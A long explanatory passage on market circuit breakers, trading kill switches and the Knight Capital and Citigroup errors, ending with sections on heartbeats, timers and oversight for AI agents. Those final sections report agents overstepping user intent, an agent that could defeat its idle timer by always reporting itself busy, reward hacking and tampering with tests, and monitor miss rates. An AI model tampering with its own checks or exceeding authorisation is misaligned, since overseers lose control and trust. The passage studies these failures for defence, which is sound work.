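Because the reference price moves, the bands limit the speed of a fall but not its total size. A stock that slid steadily by 2% every five minutes would lose more than a fifth of its value in an hour without reaching its lower band. The market-wide halt, by contrast, depends on the fall from the previous day's close, so a slow decline can trigger it. Neither mechanism reliably stops a single firm whose software is sending bad orders, as Knight Capital's did in 2012.

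### A thousand pauses in one day

On 24 August 2015, after a steep fall in Chinese shares, American shares opened sharply lower. SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds that day, about 30 times the daily average for 2025. The S&P 500 stayed less than 6% below its previous close, so the market-wide halt did not trigger.

Most of the pauses were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares or other assets but trade like a single stock. Normally a fund's price stays close to the value of its holdings, because trading firms profit from buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning many of the underlying stocks had not opened or had paused, so the firms could not tell what the funds were worth and held back. Some large funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. Many funds reopened and then hit another price band, sometimes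 the upper one as the price recovered. Pausing a fund gave buyers time to come in, but pauses in the underlying stocks made the fund harder to price.

Exchanges have since changed how paused stocks reopen. If the reopening auction would produce a price outside a set range, the exchange extends the auction and widens the range. In March 2020, New York's and Cboe's exchanges for funds used this method, but Nasdaq did not. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found that funds with extended auctions were less likely to pause again within half an hour of reopening. This comparison is only suggestive because the exchanges list different funds. Nasdaq has since adopted the same method.

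### China's four days

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after its shares fell heavily in 2015. According to *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020), a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall ended it for the day.

On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached both thresholds. On 7 January it reached both again, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. The authorities suspended the rule that night, after four trading days.

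The small gap between the thresholds was probably the worst part of the design. When trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop trading until the next day, so anyone who might need to sell had a strong reason to do it immediately. The American market had much the same arrangement in October 1997, and its exchanges later concluded that having the thresholds so close together, and the threat of closing for the day, may have added to the selling.

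The circuit breaker caused at most part of the decline in China's shares. They had other reasons to fall, including weak economic news and a declining currency, and they kept falling through January after the rule was gone. But the second threshold was so close to the first that the 15-minute pause had little chance of calming traders.

### The four American halts of March 2020

The 7% threshold first tripped on 9 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and then on three more days within ten days:

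| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Three of the halts came within six minutes of the 9:30 opening because most of the bad news had arrived overnight. When the 16 March halt began, the vast majority of S&P 500 stocks had not completed their opening auctions.

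The halts worked mechanically. All of the more than 9,000 listed stocks and funds stopped trading, and every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. The weak point was CME's futures exchange, which did not receive the automatic halt signal and relied on a conference call with the other exchanges, so its staff stopped trading by hand about a minute late. About 4,400 contracts traded during that delay, which is A in the exposure formula. Options exchanges also had to cancel about 5,000 trades that went through after the halts.

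None of this shows that the halts were useful. Guillaumie and colleagues distinguish price swings caused by news about what shares are worth from temporary swings caused by a shortage of buyers or sellers. Halts suit temporary swings because they give buyers time to arrive, but when there is real news, a halt only postpones the adjustment. A rule that measures only price treats both kinds of swing the same way. The flash crash was largely temporary, whereas in March 2020 investors were learning that much of the economy was about to shut.

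A halt can still be worthwhile when the fall in prices is justified. Kodres points out that a halt gives clearing houses, which guarantee trades, time to check that their members can pay and to collect more money from those with losses.

### The magnet effect

Exchanges publish their thresholds, so traders can see a halt coming. If they expect to be unable to sell during the halt, they may rush to sell before it, which pushes the market to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect.

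In Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's 1994 model, traders who fear being shut out by a halt place their orders earlier, which makes prices more volatile near the threshold and a halt more likely. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein took a more favourable view of halts in 1991, arguing that a pause can draw buyers back when traders have different information and are unsure what price they will get.

Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes a newer model by Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and three co-authors, who compared the same simulated market with and without a circuit breaker. During a halt, investors cannot adjust their holdings in response to news, so owning shares becomes riskier. As the market nears the threshold for a halt, some investors sell to avoid being caught with too many shares, and the price has to drop far enough to persuade others to buy. That drop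 brings the market closer to the threshold and increases the pressure to sell. In the model, the circuit breaker also lowers share prices in general.

Chen and his colleagues then looked for this pattern in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. They measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and further sharp falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster as the market got closer to the threshold.

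This fits the model, but a similar pattern would probably appear without a magnet effect. A market close to the 7% threshold has already fallen sharply, and days with large falls are volatile whatever the rules. There are also very few observations near the threshold. From the introduction of the price bands to early 2021, the S&P 500 fell 6% or more during a session on only five days, all in March 2020. A better test would compare falls of the same size under different thresholds, but such falls are too rare to provide much evidence.

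The exchanges' Working Group reached the opposite conclusion, that the thresholds were not pulling prices towards them. Its members represented the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, and it had advisers from firms such as BlackRock, Citadel Securities and Morgan Stanley. The group compared prices, volatility and orders on the four halt days with those in January 2020 and on the other turbulent days from late February to 1 May. It cited as evidence that the index fell further after the halt on all four days but stopped short of the 13% threshold, and that on 11 March it fell 6.07% without reaching the 7% threshold.

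That reasoning is weak because a magnet effect happens before a halt, so what the market did afterwards is poor evidence of whether traders rushed to sell beforehand. The near miss on 11 March is more relevant, but it is only one day. Three of the four halts came just after the opening, so there was almost no trading that day before them to study. Only the halt on 18 March followed a longer slide, of about two hours. Kodres looked at the same four halts and thought that prices had accelerated towards the threshold, as they would under a magnet effect.

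The group's claim that the halts calmed the market is also uncertain, because trading is usually most volatile at the opening and settles down afterwards even without a halt. The group's conclusions describe volatility after the halts as similar to January's, but its detailed analysis found this mainly for exchange-traded funds. Overall volatility returned only to the level of the turbulent weeks around the halts.

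Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges, the global trade association for exchanges, used detailed trade and quote records from the same four days to study companies just inside and just outside the S&P 500. They found that selling pressure eased after the halts and that traders tended to be less aggressive just before them, which is direct evidence against a rush to sell before a halt. But the halts stopped trading in both groups, so comparing the groups tests whether index membership matters and doesn't show what would have happened without a halt. The researchers also found that firms were more reluctant to offer to buy and sell after a market-wide halt than after a pause in a single stock.

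Another analysis of the March halts, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, used difference-in-differences, a method that compares changes between groups over time. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased immediately after trading resumed, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest. Overall, the analysis found that the halts helped, although they made conditions worse at first.

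The largest body of evidence comes from Europe. Guillaumie and colleagues at the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, examined trading halts in a sample of 10,000 financial instruments between April and December 2016. Volatility was significantly lower after a halt, but the gap between buying and selling prices widened. The halts did not seem to stop prices from reflecting new information. Some of the decline in volatility would probably have happened anyway, since halts begin when volatility is at a peak.

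They also found that when a security's main exchange halted, trading on other exchanges almost stopped, even though it was still allowed, because traders were waiting for the main exchange to set a price. The opposite happened with Procter & Gamble in 2010, so a local halt does not always push trading elsewhere. The effect may depend on whether traders trust the main exchange to produce a reliable price soon.

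The European results come from halts that usually affect one security, so they do not settle whether a market-wide threshold attracts selling. Together, the studies suggest that any magnet effect from a 15-minute halt at 7% is modest. The danger is probably much greater when an ordinary bad day can reach the threshold and the halt lasts until the next day, as in China. The length of the halt matters because many investors may need to sell that day, while few need to sell within 15 minutes.

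Chen recommends basing thresholds on a market's normal volatility and looking for direct signs that trading has broken down, instead of relying on price alone. He saw no obvious signs of a breakdown in March 2020 and thinks the market would probably have managed without the halts. Another option is to keep the thresholds secret so that traders cannot rush to trade just before a halt. Guillaumie and colleagues found no clear evidence for or against this, and warn that uncertainty about how long a halt will last can discourage traders from offering to buy or sell.

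### Trading through the night

American exchanges are removing most of the nightly break in trading. In April 2026 the SEC allowed Nasdaq to extend its weekday trading from 16 to 23 hours a day, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Approves Nasdaq Proposal To Expand Trading Hours* (2026). The SEC had already approved similar plans from two other exchanges. The exchanges want to serve investors in other time zones and compete with digital-asset markets that never close. Nasdaq aims to launch the new hours on 6 December 2026, with a break from 8 to 9 p.m. each evening, according to Cooley's *24-Hour Trading*. The nightly break happens regardless of prices and gives people time to find and fix problems, and it will shrink from eight hours to one.

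Few people trade overnight, so an ordinary order can move a price a long way. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) approved wider price bands from 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., also due to start on 6 December. The bands use two reference prices, the official close and the last standard-sized trade as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher. If a stock closes at $50 and falls to $46 by 7:45 p.m., it can trade between $36.80 and $60 overnight. A minimum width in dollars makes the band wider for low-priced stocks.

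Unlike the daytime bands, the overnight bands stay fixed, and reaching one does not automatically pause the stock. Its listing exchange may stop trading if it judges that the band is preventing the market from finding a fair price. The stock then stays closed for the rest of the night session because, according to the SEC, a later session is likely to have more buyers and sellers. A five-minute pause is of little use overnight if too few traders are awake to set a new price.

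The overnight bands end at 4 a.m. so that prices can adjust to the results companies often publish before the market opens. The daytime bands do not begin until 9:30, which leaves five and a half hours without bands. The exchanges describe the overnight rules as temporary and plan to propose permanent ones after studying the first months of trading.

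## Kill switches and order limits at trading firms

A market-wide halt stops every firm from trading, even if only one firm's software has gone wrong. It may not even trigger, because a firm that buys some stocks and sells others can lose a lot of money while barely moving the index. Brokers and exchanges therefore also have controls that stop a single participant. An order limit rejects orders that are too large, too numerous or too far from the market price. A kill switch cancels a participant's open orders and usually blocks new ones. American brokers were already required to have automatic order limits in August 2012, when the American broker Knight Capital mistakenly bought and sold billions of dollars of shares.

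### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Power Peg, a router function that Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

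In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician missed one server, and nobody noticed because Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg, old code that could no longer tell when an order was complete and kept sending more. Over about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

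From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight sent 97 emails to a group of staff. The emails named the router and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, staff generally did not read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up when the market opened, in an account that held trades the firm's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but nothing enforced it. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened and gave no automatic alerts. It did not display the limits either, so staff had to know them. In heavy trading, its figures also fell behind and became inaccurate.

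Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This left Power Peg active on those servers too, where more customer orders triggered it, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible response to a software fault.

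### How fast a person would have to be

Knight built up $6.65 billion of positions in about 45 minutes, or roughly $2.5 million a second. At that average rate, the account would have passed its $2 million limit in about 0.8 seconds. Nobody could have noticed the problem and pressed a switch in that time, so only an automatic control could have enforced the limit.

A manual switch could still have saved Knight most of the money. The table assumes that positions grew at a steady rate and that the loss was proportional to them:

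| Time until disconnection | Positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | $12 million | $0.9 million |
| 1 minute | $150 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The table is only a rough guide, because the real rate of loss was not steady and removing the new code made the problem worse. It suggests that disconnecting the router after five minutes would have avoided around $400 million of losses. Staff could have done this without understanding the fault, but they needed permission to disconnect first and investigate afterwards.

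### Checking orders before they leave

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block certain orders before they reach the market. The controls must reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for a customer or the firm as a whole, orders whose price or size looks wrong, and apparent duplicates. With limited exceptions, the controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot loosen them (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010).

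Knight had assessed itself in 2011 and concluded that it complied with the rule. Its staff had mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Most of the checks came before the router, so they applied to the 212 legitimate customer orders going in and not to the millions of orders coming out. A price limit applied to some outgoing orders, but not to orders that customers had sent before the market opened to take part in the opening auction, which included these 212. Knight later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC called its first enforcement action under the rule.

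One check the SEC found missing was a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer asks to buy 1,000 shares, the shares already bought plus those in orders still waiting at exchanges should never exceed 1,000. Once the router has bought 700 and has orders out for 300, the check blocks the next order, whatever the router's own counter shows. The customer's order sets the limit, so nobody has to estimate how much trading is normal.

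The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires algorithmic trading firms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send. Firms must also count how many times an algorithm has repeated its strategy. After a preset number of repetitions, the system must shut itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This limit can stop a runaway loop even if each order in it looks ordinary.

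The same regulation requires monitoring systems to alert staff within five seconds of a problem. At its average rate, Knight would have built up $12 million of positions in that time, six times the account's limit, before anyone read the alert.

### Who can pull a kill switch

EU trading firms must have their own "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders on every exchange they use. They must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that they can stop one without stopping the rest. The European Securities and Markets Authority's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a firm may use several switches and procedures instead of a single button, provided that one decision can withdraw all its orders at once.

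Cancelling orders is not enough if the faulty program can immediately send replacements. To address this, the EU regulation separately requires arrangements for shutting down the algorithm. Some exchanges combine the two steps. On one options exchange, a member can send a message that cancels its orders and blocks new ones until the member has permission to resume, according to the Federal Register (2019).

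Nasdaq's kill switch for shares can stop a firm's trading automatically. In the version that the SEC published in February 2014, a trading firm could set a limit on the value of its trades for the day. Nasdaq would email the firm as it passed 50%, 75%, 85%, 90% and 95% of the limit. If the firm exceeded the limit, Nasdaq's system would cancel its open orders and refuse new ones. The rule for restarting was stricter than a watchdog timer's. To resume, the firm had to contact Nasdaq and explain what had triggered the switch and why it was safe to trade again.

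A firm can also trigger the switch manually by lowering its limit below the value it has already traded. Nasdaq explains that the firm may give the same power to its clearing firm, which settles its trades and may bear the loss if the trading firm cannot pay. This gives someone who has money at stake but is not doing the trading a way to stop it.

However, an exchange can only stop what happens on its own market. Nasdaq runs three share markets and adds up a firm's trading separately on each. A firm with a $100 million limit on all three could therefore trade almost $300 million without exceeding any of them. Orders that Nasdaq has passed on to other exchanges don't count towards the limit, and the switch doesn't cancel them. The switch also acts only after trades have taken the firm over its limit.

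A limit's effectiveness also depends on what it measures. Knight's unwanted purchases and sales almost cancelled out, so a limit on the difference between them would have counted only about $350 million. Nasdaq's 2020 guidance describes limits on gross trading, which add purchases and sales together.

### Dead-man switches for trading software

If a trading program crashes or loses its connection, its orders stay on the exchange, where other traders can still accept them after prices have changed. Many exchanges therefore cancel a participant's orders automatically when they stop receiving messages from its computer. This works like a dead-man control, with the program's messages replacing the pressure of the driver's hand.

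Under Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*, the exchange cancels all of a member's open orders if it receives no message for two heartbeat intervals. The shortest interval it allows is 5 seconds, so even then orders can remain for 10 seconds after the last message. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes a similar check on its futures exchange, which sends a test message after an interval with no message. If the exchange has received nothing by the end of the next interval, it closes the connection and cancels the orders.

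The digital-asset exchange Kraken offers a command, *cancel_all_orders_after*, that it calls a "Dead Man's Switch". The trader's program starts a countdown on the exchange and must keep restarting it. If the countdown runs out, the exchange cancels all the trader's orders. Kraken recommends a 60-second countdown, restarted every 15 to 30 seconds, so that a brief network problem doesn't trigger the cancellation. With those settings, orders stay open for another 30 to 60 seconds after the program fails. Once the countdown has run out, the protection stays off until the program requests it again, so a program that reconnects without starting a new countdown trades unprotected.

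None of these timers would have stopped Knight, because its router was connected and constantly sending messages. At CME, any message from the participant counts as a heartbeat, so a flood of mistaken orders would keep the connection open.

CME's timer also leaves some orders in place even when it works. It does not cancel orders marked to stay open until cancelled or until a certain date. It cannot cancel any orders during the period before the opening when the exchange forbids cancellations. If the program logs out properly, the timer does not act, because the exchange treats the logout as deliberate.

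### What remains after the stop

A kill switch cancels orders but cannot undo trades. When Knight's router stopped, the firm still held $6.65 billion of positions, more than its capital could support, and it eventually lost about 7% of their value.

A kill switch can leave a firm more exposed than it planned to be. Suppose a bank buys $10 million of shares from a client and starts selling futures to protect itself against a fall in prices. If the kill switch stops trading after the bank has sold $4 million of futures, the other $6 million of shares is unprotected, and the bank can't sell more futures until it regains access or finds another route.

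| Control | Who or what triggers it | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's order limits | Broker's system, automatically | Positions and orders already accepted |
| EU kill functionality | The trading firm | Positions |
| Nasdaq kill switch | Exchange's system at the firm's limit; the firm; its clearing firm, if authorised | Positions, orders on other exchanges and some auction orders |
| Disconnection timer | Exchange's system after silence | Positions and, at CME, long-dated orders |

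The EU regulation requires firms to have another way to manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown. Firms must also be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market, and they must review and test their plans for both every year.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

Citigroup's London business had many of these controls in place on 2 May 2022, ten years after Knight. That day, a trader who meant to sell $58 million of European shares typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the entry created a basket of orders worth $444 billion, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority.

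| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked before leaving the order-entry system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 0.3% of the mistaken basket, before the trader cancelled the rest. It lost $48 million, roughly a tenth of Knight's loss. The automatic controls did much to limit the loss, but the trader had also chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day. Spreading the sales kept r, the rate of harm in the exposure formula, far lower than if the whole basket had gone to market at once.

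The controls that relied on people did much worse. The order-entry system showed the trader 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 visible without scrolling. Some were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed all the soft blocks at once without reading the full list. The trader then clicked "OK" in a second window that gave the value of the remaining orders as $196 billion.

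A missing data feed weakened two other checks. Without a price for the index, the system multiplied the 58 million units by −1, so the field the trader checked showed −58,000,000, which looked right for a $58 million sale. The warning about the basket's total value also depended on market data, so it showed only that the figure was unavailable.

The team that normally monitored such trades was on leave, and its replacements did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As European share prices dropped, the replacements telephoned other trading desks and searched the news to find out why. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) reports that a second monitoring team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders.

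The trader noticed something was wrong at 9:07 a.m. and managed to cancel at 9:10:30, after several attempts. At the average rate of selling, about $350 million of shares would have been sold in those three and a half minutes.

A hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. Another control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Citigroup had loosened that control's threshold from 5% to 15% when markets were turbulent in March 2020 and had not reviewed it since. Temporary changes to limits easily become permanent this way. *Market Access Rule*, guidance from FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, suggests that firms review any automatic controls that return temporary credit limits to normal.

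The two British regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million in May 2024. The Prudential Regulation Authority considered the failures worse because it had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup had blocked baskets above $4 billion in London and restored the 5% threshold.

Citigroup's loss also does not include any harm to other investors. A broad index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the sales, but anyone else who sold at those prices may also have lost money.

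### Order limits when AI does the trading

More recent reviews suggest that basic order limits are now common. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate checks on outgoing orders at all ten trading firms it examined. But at some firms it was unclear who was responsible for the checks, and compliance staff did not understand them well. The FCA relied largely on the firms' own assessments, documents and meetings, and such evidence can miss a dangerous gap, as Knight's self-assessment did.

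ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) addresses several of the weaknesses at Knight and Citigroup. Traders should not be able to override hard blocks, even by splitting a large order into smaller ones. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as entering the order again. To catch loops, firms should also compare the running total of an algorithm's small orders with the original order, a check that Knight's router lacked.

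In the briefing, ESMA asks firms to consider AI in their annual reviews and to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. Its main technical concern is that a model may change through many small adjustments, none of which seems large enough to require a new test. ESMA says firms should consider testing again after certain changes, including retraining a machine-learning component. If another company supplies the algorithm, the trading firm must be able to suspend it without that company's help or consent.

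The guidance does not create a separate kill switch for AI. Order limits check the price, size and number of orders, not the reasoning behind them, so they work the same way whatever produces the orders. But the limits are harder to set when a program's behaviour is less predictable. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary of the briefing, says firms should consider the full range of signals their systems might act on, including those from generative AI.

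## Signs of life from AI agents and their supervisors

A train's dead-man control checks the driver, while a watchdog timer checks the machine. Developers can check an AI agent or its supervisor, and each check catches different failures. If the agent crashes, the loss of its heartbeat signal reveals the crash even if the supervisor is asleep. But if the agent is deleting the wrong files after the supervisor has gone home, the heartbeat continues, and only a check on the supervisor would show that nobody is watching.

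Developers now routinely check agents. They have checked on supervisors mainly through permission requests, which an agent sends before a risky action and a person has to answer. In 2026, some developers began replacing these requests with automated review.

### Heartbeats, leases and step limits

The model inside an agent only produces text. A program called a harness carries out the actions specified in that text and sends the results back to the model. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogues the decisions a harness has to make, drawing mainly on a desktop harness that Joshi built. Joshi's harness ends a run after about 100 steps, each consisting of one request to the model and the actions that follow. If an agent keeps repeating the same action, the harness warns it and then stops it.

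If the model provider stops responding, Joshi's harness gives up after about ten minutes when a person is watching, and after an hour or more when nobody is. It waits three to five minutes before trying to reconnect, because some models reason for a long time without sending anything. A 30-second limit would interrupt those models while they were working normally, just as a watchdog timer would interrupt a healthy program if its interval were shorter than the longest gap between the program's signals.

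Developers who run agents on several computers can use a lease, which is a computer's claim on a task and expires unless the computer keeps renewing it. Netresearch's *ADR-104* (2026) describes a design in which the program running an agent renews its lease at every step. If the computer fails, the lease expires and another computer can take over the task. The system allows three such restarts before marking the run as failed, so a task that crashes every time cannot repeat forever. If a program detects that it has lost its lease, it stops, because another program may already have taken over the task.

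These devices work well against crashes, loops and lost connections, but triggering one does not always stop the agent's work. Temporal's *Detecting Activity failures*, a guide to software for managing long jobs, explains that when a heartbeat is overdue, the service records a failure and may start a second attempt while the first is still running. Two copies of an agent could then send the same email. In one of Joshi's tests, the harness reported that a command had exceeded its three-second limit, but the command kept running until it finished.

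### One design in detail

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out machines for running agents and gives each session two timers. According to AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings*, a session ends by default after 15 minutes of idleness, and each new request restarts the count. The machine also has a maximum lifetime, eight hours by default, and nothing restarts that count. Shutting a machine down takes up to 15 seconds. The idle timer works like a locomotive's alerter, and the maximum lifetime works like a pilot's duty limit.

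The service checks whether a session is idle by requesting the status of the agent's program, which returns "HealthyBusy" if it has work in progress and "Healthy" if it doesn't. According to AWS's *Troubleshoot AgentCore Runtime*, a busy session stays alive, while one with the status "Healthy" counts as idle from the moment its status last changed. The program may report the time of that change itself, but some programs wrongly report the current time at every check, so the idle time never builds up.

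Suppose a session starts at 09:00 with the default settings, the agent works in the background, and nobody sends another request:

| What happens at 09:40 | Status afterwards | Session ends |
|---|---|---|
| The agent finishes | Healthy | 09:55 |
| The agent finishes, but its program reports a fresh time at every check | Healthy | 17:00 |
| The task hangs without marking itself finished | HealthyBusy | 17:00 |
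| The agent starts deleting the wrong files | HealthyBusy | 17:00 |

The idle timer trips only when the agent is doing nothing, when r, the rate of harm, is close to zero. An agent that goes wrong at 09:40 can keep running for 7 hours and 20 minutes before the other timer stops it. After that, the next request can resume the session on a new machine, so the cap applies to the machine, not the job. On another type of machine, the cap can be up to 14 days. This is acceptable in a system meant to free unused machines, which is how AWS presents it, but developers should not mistake it for a safety limit.

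### Busy with the wrong task

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous. It may go further than the user wanted in trying to help, misjudge what an action will affect, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or file, or pursue a goal of its own. The agent would keep sending heartbeats in all four cases.

In one of Anthropic's examples, adapted from its log of internal incidents, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (saved lines of work on a software project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. In another example, a user asked an agent to cancel a job, and the agent picked the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague. Both agents were running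 normally and appeared to be making progress.

Some systems would count even a mistake, such as deleting the wrong files, as a sign of life. Marcus, which assigns tasks to agents, renews an agent's lease whenever the agent uses any tool, on the principle that an agent "proves it is alive by working".

A step limit eventually stops a misdirected agent, because it counts every step regardless of purpose. But an agent can do a great deal of damage in 100 steps, and a limit of ten would also stop most useful work.

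### When an agent can reach its own timer

Engineers keep a watchdog separate from the program it monitors because a crashed program might accidentally signal that it is still working. An agent that writes code could send the same false signal deliberately or as a result of an innocent repair. Suppose a user asks an agent to find out why its long jobs keep stopping after 15 minutes. The fix on AWS's troubleshooting page is to report "HealthyBusy" while work is in progress. If the agent changes its own status-reporting code to report "HealthyBusy" all the time, it disables the idle timer without meaning any harm.

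A sample program in AWS's *Handle Asynchronous and Long Running Agents* gives the model a tool that changes the status to busy. The tool starts a background task that lasts as many seconds as the model chooses. In the sample, that task is only a pause, so an agent with this tool could keep its session open without doing any work.

The eight-hour limit is harder to defeat because status reports don't affect it. But a developer can change it with an ordinary command, so an agent with permission to issue that command might be able to change it too. The agent must not have that permission, just as a program must not be able to change the settings of the watchdog that monitors it.

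There is already plenty of evidence that agents tamper with checks that stand between them and a good result. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described models raising their scores by exploiting faults in the scoring code or interfering with the test setup. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) audited 20 long programming tasks and found attempts to cheat on 15 of them. Several attempts took more than 30 steps, so a short test would have cut them off. None earned any reward, so well-protected checks can withstand tampering. These agents were trying to pass tests, not to keep running, so this is only indirect evidence about timers.

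### Challenges that test the work

A better sign of life would depend on what the agent has done. Like a challenge-and-response watchdog, a harness could let an agent continue only if its recent work passes tests or a second model's review, or matches the user's request.

Tests are the easiest of these to use where they exist, but agents can learn to satisfy a test without doing the job. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a study by Bingchen Zhao and colleagues in which agents repeatedly rewrote programs to improve their scores on a public set of tasks. The researchers then scored the programs on a separate set that the agents could not use. On a benchmark of code for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the public score without improving the separate one, as did 46.8% on a benchmark of algorithm design. A harness therefore needs some tests that the agent cannot see, but a job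 such as answering customers' letters may not have any tests.

A second model can review work that has no tests, but it misses a lot. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that agents had made to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 passed the project's usual tests, but by stricter standards 55 were wrong. Each model reviewed every change at three levels of effort, a setting that controls how much work it does before answering. Some of the results were:

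| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong changes accepted | Correct changes rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku (smallest) | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Haiku | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |
| Sonnet | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Opus (largest) | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Opus | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |

If one in six changes is wrong before review, about one in eleven of those that Opus accepts at high effort is still wrong. That improvement is worth 12 cents, but it is a poor basis for letting an agent run all night.

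These miss rates may be overestimates. For 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the original problem report may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. The sample also left out every mistake that ordinary tests would have caught, so the reviewers saw only the hard cases.

Asking the same model again may not help much. When Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the high-effort Opus reviews, the verdict never changed, although with so few repeats the true rate of change could be as high as 16%. Likewise, repeating an alarm may not help much if the driver is deeply asleep. At low effort, Opus also showed something like a reflex, accepting 18 of the 90 changes without any recorded reasoning, and six of those acceptances were wrong.

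The remaining approach is to compare each action with the user's request, as Claude Code does in a setting called auto mode. The harness immediately allows some low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. For most others, a separate model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, and checks whether the user authorised the next action. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations first, so that a persuasive one can't sway the decision. A fast first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them.

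Anthropic tested this check on 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The check also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent.

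With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent taking 200 ordinary actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm, if false alarms are independent. Stopping the agent at every false alarm would make long runs impractical, so Claude Code tells it to look for a safer way and carry on. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user, or ends the run if it can't ask one.

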